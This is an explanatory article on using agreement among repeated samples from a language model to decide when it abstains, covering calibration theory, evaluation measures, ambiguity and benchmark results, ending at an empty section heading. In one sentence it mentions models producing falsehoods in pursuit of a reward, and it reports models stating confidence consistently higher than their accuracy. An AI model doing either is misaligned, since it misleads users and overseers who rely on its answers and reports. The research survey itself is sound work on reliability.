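# Agreement among sampled answers as a signal for when a language model should abstain

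## Abstaining when only the model's answers can be seen

A large language model will usually produce a fluent answer whether or not that answer is right. Abstention means declining to answer, by a rule applied to a score. A system that abstains well shows its users fewer wrong answers but leaves some questions unanswered. One way to get a score is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the replies. The system shows the answer if the replies agree and withholds it if they differ widely. The comparison needs only the text of the replies, so anyone who can send questions to a model can make it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this method can fail because a model can also repeat a common misconception every time.

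### How one question gets several answers

A model writes in tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a token as a piece of a word, often three or four characters long, though common words may get a token of their own. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

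P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose a model must name the host city of an Olympic Games, and each city's name is a single token. With invented numbers, the first token is "Melbourne" with probability 0.7, "Sydney" with probability 0.2 and "Stockholm" with probability 0.1. After "Melbourne", the answer ends with probability 0.7 or continues with a comma with probability 0.3, and "Australia" follows the comma with probability 0.95. The model then answers "Melbourne" alone with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and "Melbourne, Australia" with probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20.

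Answers vary because the software normally draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. About one answer in five will therefore start with "Sydney", and the rest of the answer follows on from that token. An answer drawn this way is called a sample. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draw more random, and lowering it makes the draw more repetitive. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely next token, which produces the greedy answer, here "Melbourne". In theory the greedy answer never changes, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still return varying text at temperature 0.

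The example that runs through all the later calculations is also invented. Somebody sends a model the question "Which city hosted the 1956 Summer Olympics?" ten times, with randomness switched on, and gets these answers:

| Answer | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| Melbourne | 5 |
| Melbourne, Australia | 2 |
| Sydney | 2 |
| Stockholm | 1 |

The correct answer is Melbourne. "Sydney" and "Stockholm" are both wrong, but "Stockholm" has some basis because the equestrian events of the 1956 Games took place there.

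### What black-box access hides

A person with black-box access to a model can send it questions and read its answers, but can't see its token probabilities or its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the network computes on its way to each token. In the example, that person sees the ten answers in the table but not the underlying probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers who have the hidden states can train a small classifier on them to predict whether an answer is wrong.

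When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-4 did not expose its token probabilities, so they had to estimate the model's uncertainty from counts of its answers and could not run several of their comparison methods on it.

Current commercial models are, if anything, more closed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first, but the smaller GPT-6 Luna can answer without reasoning. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains that when developers send Claude models requests written for OpenAI's software library, the service ignores the setting that asks for token probabilities and rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. It also returns only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests.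 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out for Claude Fable 5.2. Developers also cannot request the greedy answer from such a model, so a method that compares the samples with the greedy answer needs a stand-in, such as one more ordinary sample.

Sampling has advantages even over having the model's probabilities. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why the probability of a particular text may misrepresent the probability of an answer. Services adjust the model's distribution before they sample from it, and the raw probability does not reflect those adjustments. Many systems also extract a short answer from a longer text. The probability of the answer "Melbourne" is then the sum of the probabilities of every text from which the system would extract "Melbourne",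 which has far too many terms to compute. The fraction of samples that give this answer estimates the sum directly.

Repeated sampling is one of several ways to estimate a model's uncertainty from its answers alone. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts black-box methods into five families, one of which asks the model to state its confidence as a number or in words. Many of the methods draw more than one answer, but the survey uses "sampling-based" only for those that estimate uncertainty from the variation or similarity among several responses.

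A few main methods turn ten answers into one number. The vote share is the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, or that match a chosen answer such as the greedy one. Other methods sort the samples into meaning clusters, which are groups of answers that some equivalence judge counts as having the same meaning. They then count the clusters or compute their entropy, which grows as the samples spread more evenly over more clusters. Another method checks one answer, often a long one, against the others.

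### The rule for answering or abstaining

Whatever the score, the system uses it in the same way. Cole and colleagues write s(q, a) for the confidence score of answer a to question q, and τ for a threshold:

- if the highest score among the candidate answers is above τ, show the answer that has it;
- otherwise, abstain.

This is called selective answering, and the idea of a predictor that may refuse to answer is much older than language models. Cole and colleagues trace it to work by Chow in 1957. Some scores, such as entropy, measure uncertainty instead of confidence, so the system answers when the score is *below* the threshold. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

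The measures below all use the same invented data, which give a system's confidence score for each of ten questions and a grade for each answer.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

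Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With a threshold of 0.75, the system answers five of the ten questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and selective risk is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 raises coverage to 80% and selective risk to 25%. With no threshold, the system answers every question and is wrong 40% of the time. The two numbers need to be read together, because a system that always abstains never makes an error. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to show both, a risk–coverage curve, which plots one against the other as the threshold changes.

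### Measuring how good a score is

The accuracy-after-rejection curve shows the same trade-off inverted. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) defines it as the accuracy of the remaining answers, plotted against the fraction that the system has rejected as too uncertain. In the example, accuracy starts at 60%. Rejecting the two least confident answers raises it to 75%. Rejecting question 8 as well lowers it to 71%, because that answer was right, and then rejecting question 7 raises it to 83%. Real curves also fluctuate like this, though less with thousands of questions.

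Two summaries of the curve are common. Farquhar and colleagues use the area under it, which they call AURAC. For the ten questions, averaging the accuracy at every cut-off from 10% to 100% of answers kept, with the tie at 0.9 split evenly, gives about 0.79. An uninformative score would average 0.60, the model's overall accuracy. A more accurate model raises AURAC even if the score is useless, so AURAC is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model is right. Cole and colleagues prefer the largest coverage at which accuracy is still at least 80%, which is closer to how somebody might run a system. In the example, that coverage is 60%.

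AUROC puts the threshold aside and looks only at ranking. It is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but the calculation is easier to follow with pairs. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, and low confidence counts as high uncertainty:

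- The wrong answers at 0.3 and 0.4 have lower confidence than all six right answers, which makes 12 correctly ordered pairs.
- The wrong answer at 0.6 has lower confidence than five right answers, which adds 5.
- The wrong answer at 0.9 has lower confidence than two right answers and ties with one. A tie counts as half, so this adds 2.5.

The total is 19.5 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.81. Ties matter here because a vote share from ten samples can take only a handful of values, so many questions will share the same one. AUROC is also the most common measure in this literature. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) found it in about 60% of 67 recent papers on uncertainty scores.

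A score can rank answers well without being meaningful as a probability. Calibration is the match between a confidence score and the actual share of correct answers at that score. If a system gives a score of 0.8 to a hundred questions and gets 80 of them right, it is calibrated at 0.8. Calibration applies directly to a vote share, which lies between 0 and 1, but an entropy must first be converted into a probability.

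Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch. The evaluator sorts the answers by score, divides them into bins, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. With two bins of five answers, the upper bin has an average score of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.12. The lower bin has an average score of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.10. The ECE is therefore 0.11, but dividing the same ten answers into five bins of two gives an ECE of 0.21. The effect is usually smaller than in this ten-answer example, but Lin and colleagues warn that the number and type of bins can change which method ranks best on real data as well.

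Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. Suppose the system gave all ten questions a score of 0.6. It would be perfectly calibrated, since 60% of its answers are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If it instead halved all its original scores, the order of the answers and the AUROC of 0.81 would stay the same, but the ECE with two bins would rise from 0.11 to 0.245. Ranking matters more for abstention, because an operator can adjust the threshold to suit a badly scaled score, but no threshold helps if right and wrong answers get the same scores. Calibration matters when the system shows its confidence to a user, or when someone chooses a threshold by reading the score as a probability.

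Real results show the same split. Cole and colleagues tested PaLM, an early Google language model, on unambiguous questions that people had typed into Google Search. They compared the probability of an answer's tokens with the share of ten samples that matched the greedy answer. Token probability was slightly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones (AUROC 0.843 against 0.830), while the vote share was better calibrated (ECE 0.103 against 0.141). At 80% accuracy, coverage was almost the same, 44.2% for token probability and 45.4% for the vote share, so someone without access to the token probabilities would have lost very little on these questions.

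All of these measures depend on how the answers are graded. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that the AUROC of one score based on token probabilities fell by as much as 45.9% when a language model replaced a word-overlap measure as the grader.

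## Why agreement should track correctness

The case for abstaining when samples disagree has three steps:

1. The share of samples that give an answer estimates the probability that the model gives that answer.
2. Across many questions, the probability of the model's top answer is close to the chance that this answer is right.
3. Low agreement therefore marks the questions where the top answer is most likely to be wrong, and the system should decline those.

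Step 1 is little more than arithmetic, but step 2 is an empirical claim about trained language models, and it holds for only some of them.

### From shares to probabilities

Each sample is drawn independently from the same distribution, so an answer's share of the samples approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. In the Olympic example, Melbourne's share of the samples happens to equal the model's probability of 0.7, but when there are few samples, the share can differ substantially from the probability.

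The estimate also depends on how the answers are grouped. Counting exact strings splits one answer into two estimates, 0.5 for "Melbourne" and 0.2 for "Melbourne, Australia". The estimate applies only to the temperature used for sampling. If the model reasons before it answers, each sample follows from a different chain of reasoning, and the share of a final answer estimates its probability over all the chains the model might have written.

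### What calibration means for whole answers

A base model learns only to predict the next token of existing text. Nobody grades its answers during this training, so it isn't obvious why the probability it gives "Melbourne" should be related to whether Melbourne is right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose and test an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

Their definition starts with a collapsing function, B, which takes a question and an answer text and returns one of a finite number of classes. A useful B puts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" in the same class, so it does the work of an equivalence judge. The probability of a class k is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it:

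π(k) = Σ P(text | question), over every text with B(question, text) = k

The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level c,

P(the correct answer is in the top class | semantic confidence = c) = c

This is ordinary calibration applied only to the top class. A model can satisfy it even if lower-ranked answers, such as "Sydney" with probability 0.2, are right far less often than one time in five.

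### Why training on text might produce calibration

For each piece of training text, the model's loss is −ln P, where P is the probability it gave to that text. Training lowers the average loss. Suppose that on questions where its top class has probability 0.7, the model is right only 60% of the time. An easy correction exists: on all such questions, scale down every text in the top class until the class has probability 0.6, and scale up everything else. The part of the loss that depends on the choice of class then falls

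- from −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696
- to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673.

The correction uses only the model's own confidence, not new facts about any question. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already make such an easy improvement. The same reasoning applies to a model that is right more often than its confidence suggests.

The difficulty is that the model has to make the correction token by token. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the rule:

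new probability of a token ∝ old probability × [1 + (f − 1) × g]

Here f is the factor that multiplies the top class's probability before the final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to 1, and g is the chance that the answer ends up in the top class if the model writes this token next. Lowering the top class's probability from 0.7 to 0.6 requires f ≈ 0.643. With one-word answers, g is 1 for "Melbourne" and 0 for "Sydney" and "Stockholm". The three weights become 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13.

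In a long calculation, g is much harder to estimate. At the first token, g is the chance that the steps the model has not yet written will lead to its most common answer. The model also needs its overall confidence before it starts, because f depends on that confidence. Calibration should therefore emerge only where the model can predict the distribution of its own answers, though it doesn't have to predict which answer is right.

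Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss, and they extend the result to models that are nearly calibrated. They also prove that a small circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities from the old ones and the values of g. The other steps in the argument are conjectures, including that a correction which is simple to represent is also easy to learn, and that pretraining finds every easily learned improvement. For the second conjecture, they cite only a weaker theorem about slightly larger networks. The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text.

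### Which models turned out calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, among others, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and checked whether the largest group matched the reference answer. They measured the mismatch between agreement and accuracy with a smoothed version of expected calibration error.

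| Model and answer style | Result |
|---|---|
| Base model, word or sentence | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base model, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Post-trained model, word or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained model, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Model size had no clear effect on the calibration of base models that answered directly. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, although earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size.

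Three versions of one Mistral model help show which kind of training harms calibration. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning on example answers still uses the loss from the argument above. Preference training and reinforcement learning use other objectives, so the argument does not imply that they produce calibrated models.

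Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the idea that a model must be able to predict its own answers. They trained small add-on networks for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated. Both prediction and calibration were poor for step-by-step reasoning and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This is only a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style, but it matches what the theory implies.

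Most systems people use today fall outside the favourable row of the table because they are post-trained, and many also reason before they answer. The theory does not justify reading a vote share of 0.7 from such a model as a 70% chance that the answer is right.

### Ranking without calibration

Abstention depends more on how well agreement ranks questions than on how well it is calibrated. For the base models that reasoned through GSM8K, a lower threshold would be enough, because their most common answer was almost always right even though it often had only a weak plurality. Overconfidence does more harm if it pushes most questions towards full agreement, because their scores are then too similar to rank them well.

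Agreement can still rank answers usefully after post-training and with step-by-step reasoning, though it is evidently a much better guide on some kinds of question than on others. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew ten answers per question from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a post-trained model, and computed the entropy of the answer groups. This entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.882 on 200 GSM8K problems, where the model reasoned step by step, but only 0.638 on 200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

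Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* that part of step 3 holds without assuming calibration when a question has exactly one right answer. If no answer has a probability above 0.4, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.4, so on average at least 60% of samples are wrong. This limits the accuracy of a random sample, but the most common answer may still be right, as it was on GSM8K.

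High agreement comes with a weaker guarantee, because a model can give nearly all the probability to a wrong answer. Tomov and colleagues bound how often this happens using the model's average loss, where loss is −ln of the probability it gives the right answer. If a wrong answer has a probability of at least 0.95, the right one has at most 0.05, so the loss on that question is at least −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. With an average loss of 0.4, this can happen on at most 0.4 / 3.0, or about 13%, of all questions. If the model is that confident on 60% of questions, at least 78% of its confident answers are right. Up to 22% could be wrong, and high agreement doesn't distinguish them from the right ones.

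### Confabulations and consistent errors

Farquhar and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even when the instructions are identical. Repeated sampling exposes confabulations because the next sample is likely to be different.

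Confabulations are different from consistent errors that a model learns from faulty training data, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. In the last three cases, the wrong answer can have a high probability, so the samples agree and the system shows that answer instead of abstaining. Even with perfect calibration, one in twenty answers with a confidence of 0.95 would be wrong, and a system with a threshold of 0.9 would show all of those wrong answers.

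Common misconceptions are a particular problem for the loss argument, because the loss measures fit to the training text. If most of the relevant text repeats a false belief, a model lowers its loss by repeating it too. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore say that their theory does not cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

How much this limits abstention depends on how many errors are consistent across samples. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations were a principal kind of error in the models they tested. They infer this because semantic entropy predicted errors better than a classifier trained on hidden states, even though the classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error as well. This evidence is indirect, since a weak classifier would produce the same result. Later studies have counted repeated errors directly.

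### Disagreement among right answers

Samples can also disagree when all of them are correct. Tomov and colleagues use the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", to which heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers. If a model gives the three answers equally often, each has a vote share of about 0.33.

In other cases the question can be read in more than one way. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer is "anagram" or "dyslexia", depending on the reading.

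Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the task, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation on the answer distribution alone can reliably separate them. For example, the same even split among three answers could come from a model that has learned three correct answers or from one that has not learned which one of three candidates is correct.

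To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues took questions with several right answers and used counts from English Wikipedia to estimate how often each answer should occur. They then scored how well semantic entropy ranked questions by the distance between the model's answer distribution and this reference, on the same scale as AUROC. Across six models, the scores were 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where they treated each question as having one right answer. The scores fell to 0.52 to 0.59 on questions that inherently have several right answers, and to 0.57 to 0.67 on questions from AmbigQA, many of which have more than one reading.

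This target is stricter than an abstaining system needs. A model that always answers "oxygen" is never wrong about the fire triangle, but its distribution is far from the reference. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) instead accept any right answer. They built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one without the context needed to answer it. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if rejecting uncertain answers works no better than rejecting at random and 1 if it works perfectly. Averaged over five models, a score based on the consistency of the samples had a ratio of 0.511 on questions with a single right answer and 0.386 on those with several. Agreement was therefore less useful when there were several right answers, but still much better than rejecting at random.

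When Goloburda and colleagues mixed the questions without context into the single-answer ones, the ratio fell to 0.358. The failure here is the opposite. The right response to a question without context was to ask for clarification, but a model may choose the same reading in every sample and so appear confident.

That tendency may also explain an apparently conflicting result in *MAQA* (2024), where AUROC dropped much more for questions with several right answers than for ambiguously worded ones. Most of the ambiguous questions seem to call for a single answer, and if a model reads them that way, its sampled answers won't vary much. Sampling may still be the better choice for ambiguous questions, since Cole and colleagues found it better calibrated on them than token probability.

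Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that error rates rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but were similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones. They also report that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so some of the disagreement that researchers count against a model on that benchmark comes from the ambiguity of the questions.

### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

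Since the samples alone can't settle the matter, a system has to ask the model something else. Hou and colleagues propose input clarification ensembling, which works with black-box access:

1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question.
2. The model under test answers each version several times.
3. The system compares how much the answers vary between versions with how much they vary within each one.

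The calculation uses entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 if all answers fall in one group:

entropy of all answers pooled = mutual information + average entropy within each version

Mutual information measures how much the answers depend on the clarification. Hou and colleagues use it to estimate the uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous question.

The "Stockholm" sample is a good test case because it could be either an error or a correct answer to a question about the equestrian events. Suppose the clarifying model writes ten versions of the question, nine about the main host city and one about where the equestrian events took place. If the model answers the first nine with "Melbourne" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20%, and always answers the tenth with "Stockholm", the pooled shares are 0.72 for Melbourne, 0.18 for Sydney and 0.10 for Stockholm, close to those in the original ten samples.

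The pooled entropy is 0.78. The entropy within a version is 0.50 for the main host city and 0 for the equestrian events, so the weighted average is 0.45. The other 0.33, about 42% of the total, is due to ambiguity. The method therefore attributes "Stockholm" to the wording of the question, and the 0.45 to the model's uncertainty between Melbourne and Sydney.

The result depends heavily on the clarifications. If the clarifying model had written one version of each kind and the system had weighted them equally, mutual information would have been 0.69 out of 0.94, or 73%, and a rare reading would have accounted for most of the uncertainty.

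Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, point out that gaps in the model's knowledge can also distort the estimate. If the model did not know about Stockholm and gave both versions the same mixture of "Melbourne" and "Sydney", mutual information would be 0 and the ambiguity would go undetected. The estimate can also suggest ambiguity where there is none, if two clarifications mean the same thing but their different wording leads the model to different answers.

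Their alternative groups the clarifications by meaning, without using the answers, and computes the entropy of the groups, which is again 0.33 in the Olympic example. On average over three benchmarks, it detected ambiguous questions only slightly better than methods that compare answers, with an AUROC of 0.633 against 0.609, but it used between 4 and 26 times fewer output tokens.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the entropy left after clarification can stay above zero even when the model's knowledge is perfect, so it doesn't always reflect missing knowledge. The fire-triangle question is already clear, so clarification changes nothing, and a model that knows all three answers would still have a leftover entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The method can therefore identify ambiguous wording, but it can't distinguish several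 right answers from ignorance.

This measure identifies ambiguous wording with varying success. On 200 AmbigQA questions, Hou and colleagues detected the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717, against 0.549 for the entropy of ordinary samples. They reached 0.898 when they replaced the generated clarifications with the dataset's own, so writing good clarifications is the weak point. Vashurin and colleagues used a related measure and got 0.60 to 0.67 on 1,971 AmbigQA questions, and 0.77 to 0.79 on questions that had been deliberately damaged. Hidden states may also help where they are available, since Staliūnaitė and colleagues used them to reach 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA.

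In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues designed another method, iterative prompting, for questions with several right answers. It adds an earlier answer to the prompt and repeats the question. The added answer should have little effect on the response if the model has learned several right answers, and more effect if it hasn't. When Tomov and colleagues tested the method on their own questions with several right answers, it scored between 0.53 and 0.60, about the same as semantic entropy.

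## Vote share under exact matching

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count identical answers. The system tidies the text of each sample, checks which strings match exactly and turns the counts into a score. It needs no second model to compare meanings, so the only significant computation is generating the samples.

### Three ways to count

For n samples and a greedy answer g, the three simplest scores are

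- greedy share = (samples that match g) / n
- top share = (samples that give the most common answer) / n
- diversity score = 1 − (distinct answers) / n

The first two are vote shares. Cole and colleagues call the first "sampling repetition" and the third "sampling diversity", although the third is higher when the samples are *less* diverse.

In the Olympic example, the greedy answer "Melbourne" matches five of the ten samples, so the greedy share is 0.5. "Melbourne" is also the most common string, so the top share is 0.5 too. The samples contain four distinct strings, so the diversity score is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Merging "Melbourne, Australia" with "Melbourne" would raise all three scores to 0.7.

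The greedy share and the top share differ when the greedy answer isn't the most common one. This can easily happen when a model reasons before answering, since the greedy chain of reasoning may end in an answer that few other chains reach. A system that shows the greedy answer should use the greedy share, because when the two shares differ, the top share describes a different answer.

The top share is also slightly too high on average. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, because the same samples are used to pick the winning answer and to measure its share. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. In ten samples, one of them will usually lead by chance, and the top share averages 0.62. Choosing the answer with half of the samples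 and measuring its share in the other half removes this bias. The greedy share doesn't have this bias, because the greedy answer doesn't depend on the samples.

The diversity score does not reflect how often each answer occurs. Ten samples score 0.7 whether they split 8–1–1 or 4–3–3. Its scale also depends on the number of samples. Ten identical answers score 0.9, but three score only 0.67. When Cole and colleagues went from five samples to ten on unambiguous Google questions, the score's AUROC improved from 0.791 to 0.814, but its calibration error rose from 0.086 to 0.152.

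### Cleaning and extracting answers

Most systems normalise text before comparing it. Cole and colleagues convert answers to lower case and remove punctuation, so "Melbourne." matches "melbourne", but "Melbourne, Australia" still counts as a separate answer. They also tried a trained equivalence model and a word-overlap measure, but neither meaningfully improved calibration on these short answers.

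If the model reasons before it answers, two samples will almost never match in full, so the system has to extract the final answer. A common approach comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), where the prompt contains worked examples that end with "The answer is" followed by the answer. The model usually copies this format, and the software then takes the first number after the phrase for arithmetic questions, or the whole string after it for commonsense questions.

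Extraction can create false agreement as well as false disagreement. The first-number rule would turn both "2 hours" and "2 hours and 30 minutes" into 2.

Software cannot always find an answer in a reply. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) marks such replies as incorrect, but an agreement score needs its own rule for them. If all unreadable replies share one label, ten of them get a vote share of 1.0. If the system drops them, two matching answers and eight unreadable replies also get a share of 1.0. It is safer to count unreadable replies in the total but never treat them as matching any other reply, which gives a share of 0.2 in the second case.

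### Choosing an answer and withholding one

Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced vote counting to make models more accurate, not to decide when they should abstain. Their method, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. With 40 samples, it raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its text gave 74.1%. Simple counting therefore did no worse, and it needs only black-box access to the model.

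"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" (Wang et al., 2022) reports that the share of samples that gave the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. It suggests using a low share as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, but does not test a system that abstains.

Voting picks the right answer if it gets more votes than any other, but abstaining by vote share works only if right answers tend to get larger shares than wrong ones. Suppose the right answer gets four votes out of ten and six wrong answers get one each. Voting returns the right answer, but a system that abstains when the top vote share is below 0.5 would withhold it. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, voting can't correct it and the abstaining system shows it. A large accuracy gain from voting is therefore not evidence that vote share separates right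 answers from wrong ones.

### Early tests with PaLM

Cole and colleagues tested the vote share as a signal for when to abstain. They gave PaLM a few example questions and answers in each prompt, drew ten samples at temperature 0.5 and graded the greedy answer. They also tested Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions.

| Model and questions | Score | AUROC | Calibration error (ECE) | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
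|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, TriviaQA | Token probability | 0.826 | 0.205 | 87.6% |
| | Greedy share | 0.844 | 0.052 | 88.1% |
| | Diversity score | 0.829 | 0.080 | 88.1% |
| PaLM, AmbigQA | Token probability | 0.731 | 0.316 | 17.4% |
| | Greedy share | 0.821 | 0.120 | 26.2% |
| | Diversity score | 0.767 | 0.114 | 16.1% |
| Flan-PaLM, unambiguous Natural Questions | Token probability | 0.833 | 0.098 | 70.7% |
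| | Greedy share | 0.797 | 0.137 | 71.2% |
| | Diversity score | 0.807 | 0.142 | 74.7% |
| Flan-PaLM, AmbigQA | Token probability | 0.698 | 0.356 | 27.3% |
| | Greedy share | 0.794 | 0.137 | 52.9% |
| | Diversity score | 0.718 | 0.148 | 28.1% |

On TriviaQA, the greedy share was far better calibrated than token probability but only slightly better at ranking, and coverage was almost the same. An operator who only needed to decide when to abstain would have gained little from using the greedy share. On unambiguous Natural Questions, token probability had the higher AUROC for both PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Cole and colleagues suggest that sampling may do better on TriviaQA because they did not remove its ambiguous questions.

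The results on AmbigQA fit that explanation. The prompt led the model to write out its interpretation of an ambiguous question before answering. The token probability covered both the interpretation and the answer, whereas the vote share counted only final answers. An answer was scored as correct if it was right for any listed interpretation. Under a stricter rule, it had to be right for the interpretation closest to the model's own, and the greedy share still had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.724 for token probability.

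Asking the model whether its greedy answer was true worked worse than any of these scores. The prompt included the model's sampled answers, and the score was the probability the model gave to the word "True". This score's AUROC was 0.740 on TriviaQA and 0.712 on unambiguous Natural Questions.

Instruction tuning slightly lowered the greedy share's AUROC on unambiguous questions, from 0.830 to 0.797. Coverage at 80% accuracy still rose from 45.4% to 71.2%, largely because the model became more accurate.

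### A hundred answers to each question

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ran a larger version of this test in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked four OpenAI models each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped the answers by string matching, and compared the frequency of the most common answer to each question with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for all four models. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, accuracy roughly equalled frequency. The larger models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. The models' stated confidence was consistently too high.

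Exact string matching may have made o1-preview look better calibrated than it is. About a third of SimpleQA answers are dates, and a model can write the same date as "October 23, 2018" or "23 October 2018". Exact matching counts these as different answers, which lowers the top answer's vote share but not the model's accuracy. If the model is overconfident, this brings its vote share closer to its accuracy.

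Wang, Xiao and colleagues repeated the measurement on five commercial models from 2026, with 50 samples per question. They used a language model to group the answers, so differences in format mattered less. On SimpleQA they found:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of top share | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.198 | 0.515 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.353 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.181 | 0.377 |
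| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 22.9% | 0.365 | 0.606 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.522 | 0.602 |

None of these models came close to the rough calibration of o1-preview. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average top share of 0.835 but was right less than half the time. Calibration errors were larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, ranging from 0.457 to 0.687. Even so, the top share was better calibrated than stated confidence in 11 of 15 comparisons across three benchmarks.

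The winner's curse explains very little of this overconfidence. Measuring the share on held-out samples reduced the calibration error in all 15 cases, but by at most 0.02. These results cover only calibration, so they don't show how well the top share would rank these models' answers.

### Five samples and one dissenting answer

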